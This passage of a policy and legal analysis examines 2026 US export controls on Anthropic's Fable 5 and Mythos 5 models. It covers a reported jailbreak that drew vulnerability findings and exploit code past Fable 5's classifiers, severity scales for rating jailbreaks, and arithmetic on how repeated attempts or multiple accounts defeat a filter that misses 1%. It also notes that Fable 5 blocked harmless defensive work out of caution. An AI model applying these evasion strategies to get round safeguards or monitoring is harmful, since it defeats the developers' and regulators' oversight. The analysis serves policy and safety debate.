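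Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough. This is easy to show for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately switched off the cyber classifiers. For Fable 5, it depended on how serious the reported jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

Harvard Law Review's essay doubts that dangerous answers were the target. It notes that Lutnick did not identify any particular answers, or any controlled product that they would help someone build or use. It adds that answers nobody has yet requested are at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release. The complaint about missing details seems right, but the point about future answers is less convincing, because every licence concerns a transfer that has not happened yet. A company that expects to provide controlled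 information cannot reasonably wait until each answer exists before applying for a licence.

If he meant access to a running model, the outcome depends on both the safeguards, which determine what a person can get from the service, and the user's identity, which determines whether the government objects. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as a shift from controlling things to controlling their use. The technology stays in the United States, while access to its capabilities crosses the border. Of the three theories, this one fits the letters best. A control on access covers the public, which a control on weights does not, and it allows Commerce to clear the less restricted version for a power company while still withholding the safeguarded one from everyone else.

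It is also the theory with the least support in existing law. BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud software were still on its website in June, and Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry relied on them. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology. Under that rule, someone who sees an item briefly, which is more than a Fable 5 user does, has not necessarily received a release of it.

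An agency may change its position, but courts generally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. Lutnick's letter, as News Times describes it, gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary.

Harvard Law Review also suggests a defence for Anthropic that would treat the versions differently. The export regulations do not cover software that its maker has widely disseminated. Only Fable 5 could plausibly qualify, because anyone could sign up for it, while Mythos 5 was for approved organisations. But Anthropic could not comfortably combine this defence with the argument about release, because if people who chat with Fable 5 never receive the software, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

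### The two grounds that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on the military-intelligence rule in section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The objection to his use of section 744.22 is mostly about breadth. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that Commerce cited a rule about the military intelligence of a few named countries to restrict every foreigner. On its face, the order covered even civilians from countries the rule doesn't name. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the risk in the model's reported offensive abilities, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

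"Military intelligence" also excludes civilian spy agencies. In an August letter to Lutnick on a different matter, the rules against helping foreign spy agencies, a bipartisan group of members of Congress explained that the 2018 Act originally left out civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). Congress added them in 2022, but BIS had not finalised the rules to implement the change. Section 744.22 therefore could not by itself support an order based on fear of China's civilian spies, or of criminals, although either might want a model that writes exploits.

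Section 4817 has no such limit to particular users, but section 4817(b)(2)(B) sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process before it identified the models as an emerging technology, and if not, on what authority it had skipped it. An export-control expert cited by Dawn said Commerce had never used this power before.

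Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from other departments. That may well be correct for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not obviously settle what Commerce must do before it names a new emerging technology under section 4817. Commerce might reply that it needed only one of the two grounds, but it would then be relying on section 744.22 alone and would still face the question of the Norwegian dentist.

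### The best case for Commerce

Commerce has said little in its own defence beyond Kessler's testimony. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, was responsible for the technical assessment. Commerce could make a fuller defence, and a better one than most commentators acknowledged in June.

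The case for the order would start with its worldwide scope. A licence rule for China and Russia works fairly well for chips, which have to be shipped somewhere. It works badly for an online service, because an intelligence officer can open an account from Lisbon or Toronto under someone else's name. If the danger is diversion, and Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, a rule limited to the dangerous countries would miss the people it was meant for. Anthropic's inability to check nationality made the order very burdensome for the company, but it is also the best argument for the order's breadth.

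Commerce could add that it had to act quickly. Fable 5 was already in public use, and a rule with notice and comment would have taken months. Interim controls exist for such situations. Part of the order was also fairly easy to defend, since even Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreign employee access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

To cover the public's access to Fable 5, Commerce would need to argue that using a model amounts to receiving it. The obvious argument is that users can distill the model. Another is that the model's answers are themselves controlled, and Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been targeting the models' offensive output rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. Either argument might persuade a judge who was worried about the facts. Both are harder to make for Fable 5 in particular, because Anthropic had built filters against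 distillation and exploit-writing, and Commerce would have to prove that those filters were failing.

The part of the order with the strongest legal basis concerned Anthropic's foreign staff and the weights, and Lutnick dropped that part for Mythos 5 on 26 June. For the order's last four days, he mainly kept the ban on foreign members of the public using Fable 5 over the internet, which would have been the hardest part to defend in court.

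A different statute might have suited him better. Harvard Law Review considers the emergency powers behind Treasury sanctions, which cover transactions as well as exports and which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which might well include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

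### A lawsuit, a bill and the control list

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes its claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and, according to Harvard Law Review, that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

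Legion dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided any of this. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of the company's lawyers says that the case was never only about Legion, and that any company building on American AI faces the same threat of disruption. She may be right, but the next company to sue will have to start again. If the judge had reached the merits, she would probably have had to decide whether Legion lost a copy of a technology or the use of a service when Fable 5 went offline. That decision would have done much to settle what the item was.

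Congress was already working on the matter before the dispute. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January. The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. The House and Senate texts are quite different, though, and would have had different effects on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

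The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate any foreign person's access, through the internet or a cloud service, to an item subject to U.S. jurisdiction if the Secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This would give Commerce most of the authority it lacked in June, but it would not settle whether the two versions are the same product. Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item, and the Secretary could then find a serious risk in the use of Mythos 5, Fable 5, or both.

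The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower. It applies only when a foreign person of concern uses cloud infrastructure from outside the United States to access an item on the Commerce Control List. Foreign persons of concern are the governments of certain countries and the companies and people under their jurisdiction. Cloud infrastructure means rented computing power on which customers run their own software. Someone who chats with Fable 5 instead uses finished software on Anthropic's computers. The control list also had no entry for either version, so the Senate's bill would not have authorised the June order against them.

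The senators who introduced that version argued that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access", according to the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). That supports the critics of the June order but doesn't prove them right, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has in order to end an argument about it.

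The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law in early December 2026. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reported that it had passed only the House. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach three export bills on chips and chipmaking machines to the annual defence bill, but the Act is not among the three that *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) lists.

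Commerce could also settle part of the matter on its own by classifying AI models. In June, Mayer Brown suggested using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS could use it to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, and developers could check their models against them. Such an entry would have to state whether a model's ability is measured with its safeguards on or off, which Lutnick never did in his letters. No such entry for AI models was publicly known by early December.

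On 16 November, BIS issued a rule that, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), rescinds the 2025 rule that would have given model weights their own entry on the export control list. The new rule covers remote access to chips rather than to models. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

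BIS's public rule thus regulated remote use by attaching the main licence requirement to hardware that physically crosses a border. BIS did not have to claim that renting a computer, or asking a model a question, is itself an export. Lutnick had made roughly that claim about Fable 5 five months earlier, in a June letter to one company.

Commerce can still send another letter. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary testing framework that President Trump set up by executive order earlier in June. In a letter of 3 August, five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability too dangerous to release (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked what legal authority it has to get a developer to modify a model by raising the prospect of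 an export control. An official with that influence can help decide what safeguards the public version will have, as well as which versions foreigners may use.

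## The Amazon report and how well safeguards must hold

Commerce restricted both versions after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The next day, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar, explained the reasoning on X: "Fable is Mythos with guardrails" (quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) on Michael Tsai's blog). He added that if the guardrails fail, Anthropic has exposed Mythos and its hacking abilities to people who shouldn't have them.

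### From a broken filter to a single product

Sacks argues that because Fable and Mythos share weights, a user who gets past Fable's safeguards is using Mythos. In his view, a regulator who treats Fable as a separate product is relying on safeguards that someone has already bypassed.

Some research supports the view that someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards is using Mythos 5. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost about a third of its performance on average, but more capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss. If that holds for Fable 5, someone who got past all its safeguards would have something very close to Mythos 5.

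It is unclear whether anyone had got past all of the safeguards. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites sources who said Amazon's report showed how to reach "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. That claim is narrower than Sacks's, and whether it supports the same conclusion depends on which portions they were.

If a single bypass were enough to make two versions the same product, no developer's safeguarded version would count as a separate product. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

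One official answered this by telling Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a filter that can be bypassed matters only if it was holding back something dangerous, which seems right. A filter that stops 99 bad requests in 100 may be good enough for a model that writes clumsy phishing emails but much too weak for one that can break into a power station. But an official who takes this view has to show that the bypass gave users something dangerous, not just that a bypass exists.

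According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that the bypass was hard to call anything but serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic's own language had lent support to that description. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said the company wrote the legal case against itself by describing its product as a munition. But a warning about what Mythos can do doesn't show what got through Fable's filter.

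Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw, so he evidently accepted that a good enough filter makes Fable safe to treat separately from the version without safeguards. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had given the company no details of the threat when it demanded the shutdown. Sacks's account is second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

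His argument does not explain why the order also restricted Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable's filter may be a reason to treat Fable like Mythos, but Mythos 5's users had no cyber classifiers to bypass, and Anthropic had already vetted them. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, mentions another possible reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised the matter when it discussed the jailbreak.

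### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The fullest public description of the report comes from Anthropic, which reviewed it with Amazon and the government. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June.

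Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including those three, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and even Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that the researchers had only obtained routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked out of caution.

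This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker little new information. It would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many attempts each model needed and how much it was told about where to look, since a flaw is far easier to find when someone points to the right file.

The comparison is much weaker as a reply to Sacks. If even Haiku 4.5 can do the exploit demonstration, the demonstration can't show whether Amazon's researchers had reached Mythos's full abilities or only a harmless part of them. To find out, someone would have to use the same bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic says the technique gave access to only one borderline behaviour, which implies that it looked into this, but it has not published such a test.

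Anthropic compared the answers that got through with answers available elsewhere, while the official who spoke of a bar compared the models behind the filters. This difference also explains why the two sides could not agree about fairness. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which Commerce left alone. An official worried about what else the bypass might release would consider GPT-5.5 a different case, because there was less behind its filters to release.

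Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. She is the only named outside expert known to have commented after reading it. But Anthropic chose her, and she was judging a document, so her view doesn't settle what other people could have done with the bypass.

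### The new classifier and who vouches for it

While the order was in force, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to detect the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but too little to help an attacker. As a result of the change, ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests now trigger the filter more often.

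Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user who tries Amazon's technique today may therefore get much the same help from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards block the request. This doesn't matter if Anthropic is right that the help was harmless, but in that case the classifier did a lot to improve relations with Washington but little to improve security. The classifier is more useful if the bypass could have led to something worse.

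Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine repeated this claim, but its source was Anthropic, and a developer's one-line summary is weaker evidence than the test results themselves. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because its own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to restrict the model.

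In June an Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The day before Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped improve the protections. She added that Fable now offered strong reasoning without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities. She did not describe the report or say whether the original safeguards had been inadequate. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 and has invested billions in Anthropic, so it gained from the model's return. It had less obvious reason to report the bypass, which makes its original complaint somewhat more credible than its later praise.

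### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence depends on the difference between getting past a filter and getting something dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this buffer the safety margin. For example, if a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in her own web shop, the classifier may block the request because it resembles the start of an attack, even though it is almost certainly harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This annoyed users, but it meant that a jailbreak that got slightly past the filter would probably unlock only harmless requests.

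Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, and every jailbreak reported by then was minor.

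That classification looks right for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but less clearly right for the exploit code. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are meant to block. Finding flaws that other models can already find is listed as "low-risk dual use", much of which lies in the safety margin, but developing exploits is listed as "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are supposed to stop. Anthropic can reply that an exploit any model could write is hardly high-risk, but its list makes that allowance for finding vulnerabilities, not for writing exploits.

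The company has also used a stricter definition of "jailbreak" that excludes minor ones. After a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5 by other means, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said the researcher had only coaxed the model past its own refusals and that the separate classifiers still worked. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) simply states that someone had bypassed the restriction within days. A rule that withdrew a version's separate status after "a jailbreak" would need to specify which definition applies.

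Universal jailbreaks matter most for Sacks's argument, because a person with a universal cyber jailbreak has something like Mythos 5, at least for hacking. Someone with a minor jailbreak has Fable 5 with a slightly smaller safety margin, and it would be strange to call that another product. Narrow harmful jailbreaks are harder to classify, because the two versions then behave alike on one dangerous task and differently on the rest.

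Failing to find a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence that safeguards hold than it sounds, because the result depends on who looked and for how long. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. Strong safeguards clearly make a large difference, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that people have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks.

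### A filter that misses 1 attempt in 100

A filter that blocks over 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who tries repeatedly. If a filter misses 1 attempt in 100 and the attempts are independent, the probability that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore about 63%, and it rises to about 95% after 300 attempts.

Measured rates for current models are of the same order. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Under the same assumption of independence, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 76% for Astra and 99.7% for Neon.

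Real attempts are not independent, however. If a filter always treats the same words in the same way, resending a blocked prompt a hundred times achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 63%, and can reuse any wording that works until someone notices. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests, so the simple formula may underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

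Monitoring lowers the attacker's chance of success. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, one account gives the attacker a chance of only 1 − 0.99^10, a little under 10%. He needs ten accounts to get back to 63%, and has to stop the developer from linking them. A large safety margin makes it harder for the developer to close accounts this way, because the filter also flags many innocent people and the developer can't close all their accounts.

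Answers that get past the safeguards may also be harmless. Suppose only 1 successful attempt in 20 produces anything that a weaker model couldn't. The chance of a dangerous answer is then 0.05% per attempt, or about 5% over 100 attempts instead of 63%. An attack that needs several different kinds of help is harder still, unless one technique works for all of them. If an attacker needs five separate answers and has 100 independent attempts at each, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, his chance of getting all five is about 10%.

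These figures describe one attacker, but a regulator has to consider everyone. If a thousand people make ten attempts each, a filter that misses 1% will let through about 100 of the 10,000 attempts. On the assumption above, about five of those will yield something dangerous, so somebody will almost certainly succeed. A rule that treats Fable as separate only if nobody can ever reach Mythos through it would therefore fail immediately. To be workable, a rule must set a limit on the number and kind of dangerous answers allowed.

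### The severity scale

In July, Anthropic proposed a way to measure that. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may not lower that level but may raise it if the formula understates the danger, for example because one answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

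El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) says the scale is used to rate jailbreaks of Fable 5 that security researchers report through a programme on the platform HackerOne. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the second.

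| Criterion | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero ends the scoring; the top score means expert-level help with severe consequences | Zero means no gain over existing tools; the top score means ability similar to a model without safeguards |
| Breadth | Zero if the technique works on a single vulnerability | Top score if it works in two unrelated kinds of attack |
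| Ease of use | Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | Top score if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Top score if anyone can look it up |

In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could give every answer in the Amazon finding, so it would be rated CJS-0 however easy the technique was to use. An official who doubted those tests, or who thought the technique could do more than the report showed, would score it higher.

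A regulator could try to base a legal test on such a scale, perhaps by treating Fable as Mythos while Fable has a known, unrepaired jailbreak at CJS-3 or above. That would be much better than Lutnick's letters, which gave Anthropic no standard to meet. It would also partly answer the question five senators asked the administration in August about isolated jailbreaks.

The scale is the wrong test of sameness, though, because it compares a jailbroken model with the tools attackers already have, while Sacks's argument is about how close jailbroken Fable comes to Mythos. If several free models could hack as well as Mythos 5 next year, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would score zero, even though it would make Fable behave identically to Mythos. A jailbreak could also score high because it took attackers well beyond existing tools, yet still leave them far short of Mythos. The Forum's top score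 for capability gain comes closer to testing whether the two versions have become the same, because it refers directly to a model without safeguards, but the lowest score on that criterion still depends on what other available tools can do.

Anthropic illustrates this movement with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But if the law used it to define a product, a rival's new release could change the legal status of Fable 5 even if the model itself stayed the same.

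The discovery criterion would cause a different problem. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores lower than one on a public website, so a single blog post could move Fable past the threshold. That makes sense if the regulator cares about risk, since publication increases it, but publication doesn't change what the product is. The scale also rates only jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so a version that nobody has tested would look like a completely separate product.

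The scale would work better as a trigger for repairs. A regulator could leave Fable and Mythos as separate products and require the developer to fix a CJS-3 jailbreak within days, or suspend the public version if it cannot. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic for a similar fix or withdrawal before turning to export controls. Someone other than the developer would have to check the score, since in June the two sides could not agree on how serious a single report was.

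No regulator could safely write either framework into a rule yet. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum's version is an initial release meant to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on it in the meantime.

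## The January 2025 rule on exporting model weights

A regulator can avoid arguing about how well a filter holds up by leaving filters out of the rule. The Biden administration did this in January 2025, days before it left office, when it added an entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091, to the export control list. The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), a note by the law firm Steptoe, describes it as the first export control on model weights. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it, but it is still the clearest official attempt to define an AI model as an item.

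### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters are the weights a model learns in training. Operations are the arithmetic steps of training, including later rounds such as fine-tuning but not collecting and sorting the data. BIS classified weights as technology for this purpose, as the E in the number indicates, but described the model as a whole as a software program.

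BIS used a very simple network with N parameters to show how to count operations. For each piece of training data, the network takes 2N operations to produce an answer and 4N to calculate how to adjust its parameters, so training on D pieces takes 6ND operations. By the same formula, training a language model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

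BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

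The rule did not control published weights, however large the model. It also did not control a closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the most capable published model using the best published methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model that was weaker than one they could download. The compute threshold for closed models could therefore rise as open models improved, but it could not fall below 10^26 operations.

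Someone could train a published model for up to 2.5 × 10^25 further operations without bringing the result under the entry. The limit was higher if a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model exceeded that figure. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, probably by mistake, since the figure in the entry is a quarter of 10^26.

The entry also dealt with models trained on another model's answers. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations spent training it. A small model trained to imitate a covered one would therefore usually have come under 4E091 itself. For this calculation, BIS treated "different checkpoints or fine-tuned variants" as one model. This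 is the closest the entry came to a rule on when two versions count as the same model, and it depended on whether they came from the same original model rather than on whether their weights were identical.

### A switched-off filter and two kinds of retraining

Anthropic probably trained the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with more than 10^26 operations, though it has not disclosed the figure. If so, the two versions would have been the same item under 4E091, because switching off the cyber classifiers involves no training and changes no parameters. Anthropic would have needed the same authorisation to send the weights to a data centre in Brazil whichever product it meant to run there. The classifiers have their own weights, but are presumably far too small to reach the threshold.

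If a developer retrained the 500-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of examples in which it complies instead of refusing, the retraining would take 3 × 10^20 operations, about 0.00025% of the original training. Under a strict weights test, the changed weights would be a new product, but their classification under the entry would stay the same. The entry was more sensible in this respect, because minor retraining did not change a model's legal treatment. For models trained abroad on chips under American control, BIS added a note clarifying that fine-tuning or compressing a model did not remove it from the entry.

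Near the threshold, the entry could require a licence to export a model with safety training but not the same model without it. A developer might use 9.99 × 10^25 operations to train a model and then 2 × 10^23 more to train it to refuse dangerous requests. The total of 1.001 × 10^26 would bring the finished model under the entry, but the copy saved before safety training would not be covered. Few models would land so close to the threshold, but all training counted towards it, whatever its purpose.

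A large further training run could change the classification. If a developer has trained a closed model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds another 4 × 10^25, the model comes under the entry, whatever the new data contains. If a model starts from published weights, the entry applies only when the added training also exceeds the allowance. Suppose a company downloads the most capable published model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and keeps its altered weights private. If it adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26 but the addition is within the allowance, so the entry doesn't apply. If it adds 3 × 10^25, the entry does apply.

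The table shows how each change would have affected three kinds of model, assuming that no published model was good enough to raise the threshold.

| Change | Closed model above 10^26 | Closed model just below 10^26 | Private model built on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside classifier switched off | Still covered | Still not covered | No change |
| Light retraining to refuse less | Still covered | Covered only if the few extra operations cross the line | Not covered |
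| Large further training run | Still covered | Covered | Covered if the total reaches 10^26 and the addition exceeds the allowance |

None of these changes takes a covered model out of the entry, but publishing its weights would, even if the file is the same one the developer had kept on its own servers behind safeguards. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises BIS for trying to control weights and then exempting most of them.

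BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. That judgment was reasonable in January 2025, although it depended on open models staying some way behind closed ones. BIS wrote the allowance for further training with beneficial uses in mind, but the allowance applied equally to someone who retrained an open model to stop it from refusing requests.

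### What counting weights gets right

The definition of 4E091 doesn't mention safeguards, but the Bureau of Industry and Security discussed them in its reasons for the control. It explained that developers build in protections that help prevent chatbots and other services from assisting with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. It added, "With access to the model weights, it is easier to remove these safeguards." The bureau therefore treated the weakness of safeguards as a reason to control every copy of the weights, rather than a reason to treat a filtered version more leniently.

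BIS's reasoning is convincing for theft and transfer, because stolen weights come without the filters. BIS also worried that a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and that copies could be sent anywhere instantly.

The test is also fairly easy to apply. Developers set a compute budget before training, so they already know whether the entry will cover a model. They don't have to argue with officials about the severity of a jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and they can't avoid the control by adding a filter or renaming the model. The provision on data from other models closes another loophole.

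The entry was hard to avoid through filters or paperwork, but a developer could still stay under the compute threshold by training more efficiently. BIS had just chosen compute as its measure of capability, but it also observed that closed-model developers were getting more capability from the same compute because of improvements they had not published.

### What it leaves out

BIS put no new restrictions on apps or APIs. It wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed secure. Under 4E091, a developer could have switched off every filter and sold access worldwide, subject only to any other applicable export rules. BIS seems to have assumed that developers would keep their safeguards, but it did not require them to.

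Enforcing 4E091 in June 2026 would therefore have done almost nothing about the bypass that alarmed officials. Foreign users of Fable 5 received the model's answers, not its weights. Anthropic's foreign staff had access to the weights, but BIS had exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed allies from the deemed-export requirement. Lutnick's first letter covered both the foreign users and the foreign staff. This objection applies only to relying on 4E091 alone, since Commerce could in principle have kept it for the weights and written a separate rule for access.

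The second weakness is that training compute is a poor guide to a model's dangerous capabilities. One of the risks BIS described was that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons, but such a specialised model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The entry would also have covered a model trained with more compute than that on only harmless text.

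BIS considered risk only after it had classified the item. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies headquartered in the listed allies if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS would normally refuse licences for companies headquartered elsewhere. The item was therefore the same for everyone, and the decision depended on who would receive it and how they would protect it. This avoided a problem that Lutnick's letters created, because a regulator can approve one recipient and refuse another without pretending that they are asking for different products.

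### From announcement to rescission

Sources describe the rule as rescinded, about to be rescinded or simply not enforced, mostly because they were written at different times. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) appeared about eighteen months before the rule was rescinded. Commerce itself "announced" a rescission on its website but "initiated" one in the PDF of the same press release.

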